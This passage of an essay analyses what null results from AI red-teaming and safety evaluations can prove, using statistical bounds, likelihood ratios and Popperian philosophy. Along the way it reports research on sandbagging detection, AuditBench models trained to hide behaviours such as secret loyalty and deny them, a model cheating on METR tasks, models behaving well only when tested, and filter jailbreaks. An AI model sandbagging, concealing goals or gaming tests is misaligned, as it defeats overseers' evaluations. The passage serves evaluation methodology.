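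This calculation assumes that the rate of breaks is constant and that any hour of testing is equivalent to any other. Skilled attackers violate both assumptions because they learn. Suppose every attacker needs 30 hours to work out how a filter behaves, and then finds a break every 50 hours on average. A bounty in which 150 people work for 20 hours each will record 3,000 hours and no breaks. If 30 people work for 100 hours each, the total is the same, but about 23 of them will find a break. The first bounty's results would suggest a rate of at most one break per 1,000 hours, but attackers who continued past 30 hours would find breaks at 20 times that rate.

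Attackers can also copy each other's published methods, so the first of those 100 breaks may be enough.

Counting people instead of hours avoids part of the problem. None of the bounty's 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. This gives an upper bound of 1.6%, or about 1 in 62, on the share of similar people who might find one with similar time, feedback and pay. But if only ten of the 183 had been experts, the bound for experts would be 26%.

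The totals depend on how the organisers counted. In the later tests, Cunningham and colleagues relied on red-teamers' own reports of how long each attack took to develop. They counted attempts only from users whose messages the filter refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the system for something else. This rule is sensible, but it could also exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggers the filter.

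### What failure-free running predicts

Engineers faced the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident anyone could be in a program that had run for a long time without failing. They took a Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it after the test. For an observer who starts out treating every possible rate as equally plausible, the probability of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

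t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 3,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 3,000 without one, but only a 3% chance of running another 100,000. One common requirement for civil aircraft allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, this observer would first have to watch the program run without one for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

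Under the same assumptions, the average forecast for 100,000 hours of attacks is about 33 breaks, and 100 is again the 95% limit. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, since people usually know something about a system before they test it. But they also show how heavily the conclusion then depends on the prior belief. In one example, an observer wants to conclude after 1,000 hours without a failure that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior belief that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 46% chance, so the test adds only four percentage points.

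A developer might base a strong prior belief on its track record. If it starts with no view of its own methods and its last n products all met their target, the formula gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of doing so. Four successful filters in a row would justify 83% confidence in a fifth. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones. Similarly, a patch can introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the patch are weaker evidence about the patched version.

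In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 newsletter article looking back on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, they wrote, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides if an output is correct. Automated red-teaming has the same weakness. A program might record no successes in a million attempts, which gives an upper bound of three in a million on the success rate. But if its grader can't recognise one type of harmful answer, the bound doesn't cover that type, and more attempts with the same grader won't fix this.

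### How much a null result should change our minds

An upper bound describes how often a procedure succeeds, but a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether the model is unsafe. A procedure might fail even on an unsafe model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to relate the procedure's success rate to whether the model is unsafe. The paper is a single-author July 2026 preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and does not claim that it is new.

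Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one. If n independent trials find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. These examples use Kaur's illustrative rates, recalculated here, and start from a 50% chance that the model is unsafe:

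| Test that found nothing | q₁ | q₀ | Λ | Bits | Chance model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 44% |
| One campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.17 | 10% |
| One campaign | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 40% |
| Five campaigns | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 2.92 | 12% |

Every campaign in the table succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time. A single failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence when q₀ is 0.1, about as much as 4,400 of the fixed prompts, but only 0.58 bits when q₀ is 0.85. Five failed campaigns at the higher q₀ provide less evidence than one at the lower q₀.

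A high attack success rate against unsafe models is therefore uninformative without the rate against acceptable models. If red-teamers succeed 90% of the time against both, Λ is 1, and their failure against a new model doesn't help determine which kind it is. This could happen if the grader flags harmless answers or if many of the test requests are harmless.

Kaur also argues that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, a clean run provides 3.8 bits of evidence and one harmful answer provides 2.8. The figures are correct, but the comparison is odd because both results favour the acceptable model. An unsafe model would give about five harmful answers on average and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful answer is also reassuringly few. With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate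 half the unsafe rate, one harmful answer favours the unsafe model only if the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. Whatever the rates, a harmful answer that testers can reproduce shows that the model can give it.

### What counts as one trial

The exponent n in the likelihood ratio is easy to inflate. Suppose an expert spends a day attacking a filter and sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last. Kaur counts the campaign as one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Someone who counted them as 100 trials at the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would calculate 317 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. A second trial requires restarting the procedure with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

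Even with simple benchmarks, evaluators can confuse the rate per prompt with the rate per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which states that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the number could be anywhere from 4 to 20. The report therefore doesn't give the rate per response, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

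Repeated trials on the same material provide less information than the same number of trials on different material. The fictional Heron 2 failed all of its 100 runs, 20 on each of five simulated networks. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be 3.0%. But if each network is either breakable or not, all 20 runs on it must end the same way, so the testers have only five independent trials and the bound is 45%.

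Most cases lie somewhere between. Statisticians describe how alike the results within a group are with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With m trials in each group, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For Heron 2, a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective number of runs from 100 to about 34 and raises the bound to roughly 8%. Kaur warns that putting n_eff into the earlier formula is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between groups. That model gives Heron 2 a bound of about 5%. The testers can't estimate ρ from their own results because all 100 runs failed, leaving no variation. They would have to take a value from tests of other models or assume a high one to be safe.

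### Measuring detection with positive controls

To know q₁, testers need a positive control, a model that definitely has the capability or weakness. They run the same procedure on it and record how often they detect the capability or weakness. This probability of detection is close to what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls the severity of a test. Kaur believes that AI companies routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

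*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) measures both rates for a sandbagging detection method that flags models with unusual answer patterns. The study set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 genuine models, so q₀ is 0.1. It then tested the method on models set up to sandbag in different ways. In one comparison, the method caught 10 of 11 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 2 of 11 with uniform sandbagging. If the method flags nothing, that result provides 3.3 bits of evidence against targeted sandbagging and 0.14 bits against uniform sandbagging. With only 11 runs, the true detection rate for targeted sandbagging could be as low as 59%, which would reduce the 3.3 bits to 1.1.

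Controls can also be easier to detect than the behaviours they stand in for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat tools, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the investigated model to continue.

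The results behind that average differ greatly between types of control. Sheshadri and colleagues created some of the hidden behaviours by training models on documents that described them, and others by training on examples of the behaviour itself. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. It helped much less on models trained on examples, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had been trained with a stronger method to keep the behaviour secret. A company that tested its audit only on the easier models would greatly overestimate q₁. A model that hid a behaviour without being trained to might resemble neither group.

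q₀ is harder still, because testers would need a model they know to be acceptable. AuditBench doesn't supply this figure, since every one of its models is hiding something. The investigator must also always make ten guesses, so it would name ten suspicions about an innocent model too. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for q₀ where nobody can estimate it. This errs on the side of caution, because a higher q₀ makes a null result count for less.

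### Testing for absence

Most scientific studies assume that there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse this by putting the burden of proof on whoever says the capability is absent. They start from a safety threshold p₀ and ask when the results justify concluding that the model's true success rate is below it.

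To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%, the model must fail 299 independent trials in a row, or succeed no more than once in 473. A fairly safe model can easily miss this standard. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success, and even one with a rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance. A test with few trials can't rule out a dangerous rate or reliably clear a safe model.

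Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each trial and stops once it is strong enough. They report that when the capability is absent, this test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. They applied their methods to published evaluations and report that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

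A company that tests for many capabilities needs more trials for each. To be 95% confident about ten capabilities together, the Bonferroni correction allows each test only a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 528. The same problem affects types of failure that nobody has seen. The rule of three covers only one such type at a time, so *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls for bounds that account for how many there may be.

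Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, seem to give the opposite advice, warning that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They discuss studies of whether an AI model makes people better at harmful tasks. These studies usually start by assuming that it doesn't, so a strict correction makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test starts from a different assumption, so a strict correction makes it harder to declare a model safe. By either paper's reasoning, a finding of "no significant difference" from a small study would not be evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that the effect lies within limits they chose in advance, and to use enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry them.

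Comparing two models' harm rates takes far more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. By Kaur's calculation, testers need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is only 23%.

### Trials that do not resemble later attacks

These figures hold only for the procedure and inputs in the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. A model's score on some of the questions predicts its score on the rest, but real tasks don't come from the set. Kaur describes an extreme case, in which a model is harmful only on one kind of request that is very rare in the test but very common in use. A clean result then sets no limit on how often users will see harm.

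Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. This is expected, because most people who write to chatbots are not attacking them. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

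For tasks with several steps, the result also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test in which two Gemini models had failed ten times at each of a task's four steps. The testers had started the models at each step in turn, because a model that always failed the first step would never have reached the others. If the steps are equally hard, 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% per step at 97.5% confidence.

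Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then asked how many attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169, and a computer-assisted proof raises that lower bound to 185. If the model keeps its progress, as a person can by writing down each step that worked, the answer is 10. For a small success rate p, the chance of finishing four steps within B attempts is roughly Bp⁴ if failures erase all progress and (Bp)⁴/24 if they erase none, so extra attempts help far more when the model keeps its progress.

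Both answers assume that the model does no better from situations it reaches itself than from those the testers prepared. The test didn't check this. They also assume that no hidden factor links the attempts. If two steps are independent and each succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of passing both at the first try is 0.25%. The chance rises to 5% if one hidden factor decides both, such as whether the model recognises the type of system.

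When a search finds no failures, testers can learn more by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this by estimating how likely each test query is to elicit the behaviour, then extrapolating from the riskiest queries to the much larger number a released model will receive. This can forecast risk at scales no company could test directly. But the method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, which is plausible for ordinary users and much less so for an attacker looking for a kind of query nobody has tried.

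### From sample size to permitted claim

Kaur turns the calculations into a ladder of claims, each of which needs more independent trials without a harmful answer than the one above it. The columns give the harm rate of an unsafe model, and an acceptable model has half that rate:

| Claim after a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a stated bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
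| The odds that the model is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

These numbers follow from the formulas above, and the third row is the rule of three in reverse. Kaur's summary slightly overstates what current public benchmarks can support, saying that they are large enough for every claim in the 1% column. The largest has 2,100 prompts, but AdvBench's 520 are too few for the 100-fold claim, and the 400 in HarmBench, another common benchmark, are too few for the 10-fold claim.

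The ladder also depends on which rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable rate were a hundredth of the unsafe rate instead of half, the 100-fold claim in the 1% column would need 463 prompts instead of 915. The test measures neither rate, so a company could reach a higher rung by choosing convenient rates. Kaur wants companies to set their decision criteria in advance.

The evidence a company needs before releasing a model depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe, and let Λ be the factor by which a failed search multiplies those odds. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, release is justified only when Λ is at most 1/(L × O). A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay therefore needs a Λ of 0.01 or less.

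Kaur concludes that a few hundred prompts can support a useful claim about common harms, so critics who call safety benchmarks worthless go too far. For harms as rare as 1 in 100,000, even halving the odds takes more than 100,000 trials, which Kaur treats as the practical limit. For harms that rare, companies would need either a more discriminating procedure or a different kind of evidence.

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, which a company would fill in for each type of harm. Heron 2's results show how much of it a fairly careful report can leave blank:

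| Fields in the template | Entry for one version of Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Type of harm and attacker; elicitation procedure | Network intrusion by a moderately skilled criminal group; scaffolded runs after 120 hours of expert elicitation |
| Trial unit; number of trials; successes; generations per prompt | One run; 100; 0; 20 per network |
| Intra-cluster correlation; effective sample size | Unknown; between 5 and 100 |
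| Exact 95% bound; bound adjusted for clustering | 3.0%; up to 45% |
| Smallest effect the test should detect; power to detect it | Not set |
| Evidence threshold; q₁ and its control; q₀; bits per trial; likelihood ratio | Not measured |
| Similarity to real use; consistency when testers reword prompts; success of unfamiliar attacks | Not measured |
| Permitted claim; whether the harm is probably too rare for null results to rule out | An upper bound; unknown |

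Kaur says that companies can fill in the template mostly by reporting what they already know. That is true of the counts but less true of q₁ and q₀, which require running the whole procedure again on other models. Reporting the counts would be a good start, since developers rarely seem to do it. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Without the number of trials, a reader can't apply even the rule of three.

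## Whether to say "survived testing" or give an unconditional verdict

Kaur's ladder sets how many clean trials a claim needs, but the company still has to decide how to word the claim. After a search that found nothing, it could write that the model "cannot" do something, that the claim "survived testing," or something in between. Philosophers of science have long had a similar argument about what a scientist may say about a theory that nobody has managed to refute. The older works do not discuss AI, so applying their arguments to evaluations is an inference, except where a recent paper does so explicitly.

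### What one success refutes

"No elicitation makes this model do X" covers every prompt, tool and training method, including those not yet invented. One successful elicitation would refute the claim, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He noted that a law of nature can be rewritten as a ban. The conservation of energy, for example, becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine." A single working machine would refute it, but nobody can search the whole world to confirm that none exists. Popper reserved the term "strictly universal" for statements without proper names, so a claim about the fictional Heron 2 would not quite qualify, but the same logic applies because the claim covers an unlimited number of elicitations.

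Finding a suitable prompt would prove the opposite claim, that "some prompt will get Heron 2 to break into a network," but no failed search can refute it. A critic who says this about every new model can therefore never be proved wrong. Popper noted that such claims become testable once they include enough detail. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. Similarly, testers can do little with "there must be a jailbreak," but they can test "role-play lasting more than 20 messages gets past this filter."

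Limiting a universal claim to a stated elicitation and effort also makes it testable, but the limited claim can take two forms that are easy to confuse. "Heron 2 failed in all 100 runs" is a record that anyone with the logs can verify completely. "Heron 2 will fail again if someone repeats these 100 runs" is a prediction that another team can test. A developer who publishes the record usually hopes readers will also believe the prediction.

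A success must be genuine before it refutes anything. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, completed some of METR's tasks by cheating. Popper held that refuting a theory takes a reproducible effect, not a few stray observations. He told a colleague that in some cases nobody has to actually reproduce the effect, provided that others can check the report. If someone reports a family of white ravens at the New York zoo and the birds die before a visitor arrives, the visitor can still question witnesses and examine documents. Similarly, others can't reproduce a jailbreak once the company has patched the filter it worked on, so testers need to keep the transcript and the version number.

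Even after an attack has genuinely succeeded, a determined author can rescue almost any claim. Popper lists several ways to do this, such as adding a convenient assumption, changing a definition, or questioning the experimenter's reliability. He quotes the chemist Joseph Black: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena." A company with a broken filter could say that the attack was not universal, that the attacker's tools fell outside the attacker model, or that the fault lay in another component. Any of these may be true. Anthropic had a good reason to exclude the bounty report that succeeded because of a fault in how answers were cut off, and readers can judge the exclusion because Anthropic disclosed it.

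Popper's rule was to accept a new assumption only if it makes the theory more testable, and to treat a theory with changed definitions as a new one that needs fresh tests. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) describes a similar rule from Imre Lakatos, under which the added assumption must explain something more and not just reinterpret the failure. The timing of a condition therefore matters in evaluations. A company that says before the test that its claim covers only people typing by hand has made the claim more precise, but if it adds that condition after a program has broken the filter, it owes readers a new test.

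### Why one case does not refute a rate

Many evaluations measure how often something happens, and a single case does not refute a claim about a rate. Suppose a developer claims its model gives harmful answers to at most 1 in 1,000 requests. If the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a test with 520 independent requests will produce at least one harmful answer 41% of the time, at least two about 10% of the time, and at least three 1.6% of the time. Even 520 harmful answers would be possible, though extremely unlikely.

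Popper recognised this as a serious threat to his account. If a coin we believe to be fair keeps landing heads, we will abandon that belief in practice, but no finite run of heads strictly contradicts it. To reject a probability, people must first decide to treat sufficiently unlikely results as ruled out. With a limit of 5%, a tester would reject the developer's claim after three harmful answers and keep it after two. With a limit of 1%, rejecting it would take four. The limit is a convention, so a report that declares a rate claim refuted or not refuted needs to state it. Buchholz and Raidl also note that Popper's falsification does not directly extend to hypotheses about probabilities.

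Popper's second convention forbids explaining a reproducible effect as a series of accidents. Without it, he pointed out, someone could explain even the law of gravity as a coincidence, given a universe that lasts long enough. A developer could likewise attribute every jailbreak to the expected failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the same prompt works every time, luck doesn't explain it, because that prompt's success rate is close to 100% even if the average over all requests remains below 0.1%.

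A reproducible jailbreak can therefore refute "the model cannot be made to do this" without refuting the claim about the average rate. The average may be what matters for ordinary users, who come across the bad prompt only by accident, but a low average offers little protection against an attacker, who will choose the prompt that works.

### Corroboration as a dated report

Popper called a theory's record of standing up to tests its corroboration. He wrote that we should assess "what tests, what trials, it has withstood" instead of discussing how probable a hypothesis is. A statement of corroboration means that the accepted observations do not contradict the theory. It also reflects how testable the theory is and how severe the tests have been, up to a stated time. "Survived testing" is close to an everyday version of "corroborated."

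A theory needs more than agreement with existing evidence to be corroborated, since anyone can invent any number of theories that fit it. The number of confirming cases also matters little. Popper noted that there were far more observations of black crows than measurements of the electron's charge, yet he considered Robert Millikan's value for the charge better corroborated than "All crows are black." He thought the severity of the tests mattered more, and that a precise claim can be tested more severely because it has more ways to fail. A new kind of test can also add much more corroboration than another test of a familiar kind. If a filter has already blocked 1,000 reworded requests for the same recipe, blocking another 1,000 would corroborate it less than withstanding its first automated attack.

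Unlike truth, corroboration always holds as of a particular date. Popper wanted every statement of corroboration to carry something like a subscript showing which evidence it rests on. Five days into its public demonstration, Anthropic could correctly have said that its filters had survived five days of attacks. Participants broke them over the next two days. The statement about five days was still accurate, but anyone who had shortened it to "the filters survive attacks" would have been wrong. Popper added that passing later tests cannot restore a refuted theory's good standing. By the same reasoning, a patched filter is a new system whose record starts on the day of the patch.

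Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies this approach to AI, treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance, because the range of possible inputs to a capable model is practically unlimited. The paper proposes a code of research practice intended to let outsiders inspect and contest the evidence, but the code does not certify any system as safe. Navaie compares this to clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient but still make claims about treatments more reliable.

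### Salmon's objection

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to predict what will happen next, and a record of past tests does not include a prediction. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) made this his main objection to Popper's approach. Popper rejected induction, the inference from past cases to future ones, and insisted that a theory's corroboration is only a record of its past performance. Salmon asked why, in that case, anyone should act on the best corroborated theory.

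Many incompatible theories fit any set of observations. Heron 2 failed in 100 runs, each of which the testers stopped at 50 million tokens. Those failures are consistent with the claim that Heron 2 cannot take over these networks, and also with the claim that it can but needs 60 million tokens. The two claims make opposite predictions about a run of 60 million tokens, and the test results don't favour either.

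Among unrefuted theories, Popper favoured bold ones that say a great deal and have stood up to criticism. Salmon replied that this may suit a scientist looking for explanations, who can learn a lot from a false prediction, but that people who must act need their predictions to be true. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which scientists assembled under the West Stands at the University of Chicago. They had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction or whether it would spread and engulf the city.

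Salmon considers replies from Popper and from the philosopher John Watkins, who defended him. Watkins said that a person who has to act should choose the better corroborated hypothesis, "since he has nothing else to go on." Salmon answered that the person could also flip a coin or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters. Watkins must therefore mean that the person has no other rational basis for choosing, but this assumes that corroboration is a rational basis, which is what he needs to show. Popper said that nothing is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon thought this missed the point, because if no method of prediction has any justification, someone could defend making predictions from Chinese fortune cookies in the same words.

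In his most careful reply, as Salmon quotes it, Popper held that we should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that it is true, but that we should prefer the best tested one as a basis for action. Salmon responded by distinguishing predictive content from predictive import. A sign that reads "No smoking, please" predicts nothing, but it may well affect what happens in the room. A statement of corroboration also predicts nothing, but the instruction to act on the best corroborated theory determines which predictions people use. Salmon argued that Popper and his followers had never justified that instruction.

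Salmon suspected that Popper was really relying on a belief that the world is regular, which would reintroduce induction under another name. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a post on a blog about Popper's philosophy, replies that this belief is itself a conjecture, which people should keep as long as it withstands criticism. On this view, people guess that nature is regular and look for faults in the guess, rather than inferring the regularity from the past.

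That reply may keep Popper's position consistent, but it gives little help to someone with a decision to make. "Next month's attacks will resemble last month's" is also a conjecture, and a company needs some reason to believe it about attacks on its own filter. Popper's distinction between preferring and relying is more useful. A company that must buy one of two filters can prefer the better-tested one without believing that it is safe. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model can usually wait instead, so it must judge whether the filter is good enough. Judging it good enough means relying on it, which Popper himself says the record does not entitle anyone to do.

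Salmon is therefore right about release decisions. "One high-risk attack in 1,736 hours" does not justify a release without a premise about future attackers. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free running includes such a premise by assuming a constant failure rate and a particular starting belief. Reporting the record separately lets readers accept it and still dispute the premise.

Evaluators have an advantage over scientists who study nature because they can keep an exact copy of what they tested. Popper recounts a common argument that old experiments never suddenly produce new results, and that only new experiments overturn a theory. Project Zero, for example, got a similarly low score when it repeated the buffer overflow test from Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* with the original prompt, and only a new experiment with better tools overturned the conclusion. For a fixed version of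 a model, then, the main doubt is whether elicitation that nobody has tried would change the result. If a company keeps changing a model behind the same name, even repeating the old experiment may give a new result.

### Severity as a repair

In Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, passing a test makes a claim more credible only if the test would probably have detected a flaw had there been one, as summarised in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026). Popper also demanded severe tests, but he tied severity largely to how testable a theory is, whereas Mayo ties it to how the test would have turned out if the claim were false.

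For simple trials, we can calculate this with the formula for at least one success in several attempts. To get the minimum chance that a test would have exposed a false claim, we put in the lowest success rate that would make the claim false. These are the results for Heron 2's 100 runs, treated as independent:

| Claim about Heron 2's success rate | Minimum chance that 100 runs would have exposed the claim if false |
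|---|---|
| Below 10% | more than 99.9% |
| Below 3% | 95% |
| Below 1% | 63% |
| Below 0.1% | 10% |
| Below 0.01% | 1% |
| Exactly zero ("cannot") | 0% |

The same 100 runs are a severe test of "below 3%" and almost no test of "below 0.01%." "Cannot" gets the lowest figure because, if it is false, the true rate could be arbitrarily small, so no number of runs guarantees any particular chance of a success. The arithmetic is the same as for the upper bound from a clean run, but it makes clear that a test is severe only relative to a particular claim. "We tested the model severely" is therefore incomplete unless the developer names the claim. No such formula exists for human red-teamers, so testers would need a positive control.

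Coston builds a test on this principle for algorithms that make predictions about people. An algorithm meant to predict which applicants will do well at a university might really be predicting their gender or race. The test checks whether the algorithm's predictions fit the intended outcome better than they fit the forbidden one, and an algorithm with this fault is unlikely to pass. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Coston calls a failure to pass inconclusive because a sound algorithm may also fail, so the result does not show that the algorithm was predicting race. Yet the test's label for that result is "indiscriminant," which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that the algorithm has the fault.

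Severity partly resolves Salmon's objection. If a test would very probably have found a fault but did not, that is a reason to believe the fault was absent under the tested conditions. Salmon could still ask why this should hold under other conditions, and severity does not explain why. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would pass however many runs the testers did. Navaie warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of such deception. The warning is fair, but someone who treats failures as proof of danger and passes as signs of deception holds a view that no test could refute. To avoid this, testers would have to say beforehand which observations would count against deception.

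### The quarrel over "validated" models

Earth scientists had a similar argument about their computer models. In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in the journal *Science* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Verifying a model means establishing that it is true, which they thought possible only for closed systems, such as those of pure logic. An aquifer is open, because its behaviour depends on rock and water that nobody has fully measured. Different models can also produce the same output, so a match with observations does not show which of them is right. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can only partially confirm a model and that its predictions always remain open to question.

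Modellers objected that this set an impossible standard for "validation", a word they needed. The ecologist Edward Rykiel argued in 1996, in *Testing ecological models*, that validation means a model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets specified performance requirements, not that the model is true. On his account, modellers must state a model's purpose, the criteria it has to meet and the context in which it will operate before they can validate it.

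The two sides disagree less about evidence than about vocabulary. Rykiel's "validated" is a conditional claim, and it is reasonable as long as the purpose, criteria and context are stated with it. Oreskes and colleagues had good reason to worry about the word being used without those conditions, especially with a public that takes "validated" to mean "correct." Similarly, an engineer may write "robust" in a system card to mean that a filter met a target in a specified test, while a customer takes it to mean that the filter works.

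In one respect, an AI model is a more closed system than an aquifer, because its developer has all its weights and can rerun it exactly. But its behaviour also depends on prompts, tools and later fine-tuning, which are as open as a natural system. The comparison with aquifers therefore applies better to claims about what people could do with a model than to claims about its score in a fixed set-up.

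### Four ways to word one result

Suppose Heron 2's developer wants to summarise its 100 failed runs in one sentence. The table compares four ways to write it. This comparison is an inference from the arguments above, and Popper, Salmon and Mayo did not make it themselves.

| Wording | What it asserts | What would refute it | What readers may infer | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heron 2 cannot take over an office network." | No elicitation will ever succeed | One genuine success by any method | Nobody needs to take precautions | Badly, as tools and budgets improve |
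| "We have no evidence that Heron 2 can take over an office network." | The developer knows of no such evidence | Proof that the developer had some | Somebody looked hard | It becomes outdated when the developer learns of a success |
| "The claim that Heron 2 cannot do this survived 100 runs on five simulated networks." | A fact about past tests | An error in the logs or the scoring | The claim will survive the next test too | It stays true but becomes less relevant |
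| "In this set-up, Heron 2 succeeds in fewer than 3% of runs, with 95% confidence." | A limit on the success rate under stated conditions | Too many successes when someone repeats the set-up | The limit applies to other networks and attackers | Well for that version and set-up, poorly for new methods |

"No evidence" can be the least informative wording, though it sounds the most modest. A company that has never tested Heron 2 could publish the sentence truthfully. It becomes useful only if the company adds what it did to look for evidence, and most of the information is then in that addition.

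"Survived" suits safeguards better than capabilities. A filter can survive an attack, but when a model fails to hack a network, what survives is the hypothesis that the model can't do it. The third sentence in the table is therefore awkward, and "Heron 2 did not succeed in any of 100 runs" reports the same fact more plainly.

Of the four sentences, only the one with the bound both limits what the model does in the tested set-up and depends on the amount of testing. It also has more ways to be wrong. If all the runs on a given network were certain to end the same way, the limit should be 45% rather than 3%, but the record of 100 failures would still be correct. The bound is also harder to refute than "cannot," because one success is not enough. If the true rate were 3%, 100 new independent runs would produce seven or more successes only about 3% of the time, so seven successes would be good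 grounds for rejecting the bound.

A developer can report both the test record and a bound on the success rate, as in "Heron 2 did not succeed in any of 100 runs on five simulated networks; if the runs were independent, its success rate in this set-up is below 3% with 95% confidence." A reader who doubts that the runs were independent can ignore the bound and still use the record.

### The case for a flat verdict

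Critics usually underestimate the case for unconditional verdicts. Part of that case comes from Popper, although he was writing about scientific theories, and the rest is a reconstruction of what a defender could say.

Applying a rule requires a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a company releases the model or whether a regulator permits it. If the testers give a paragraph of conditions instead of a verdict, an official has to turn those conditions into a yes or a no. That leaves the hardest judgement to someone who usually knows much less about the model than the testers do.

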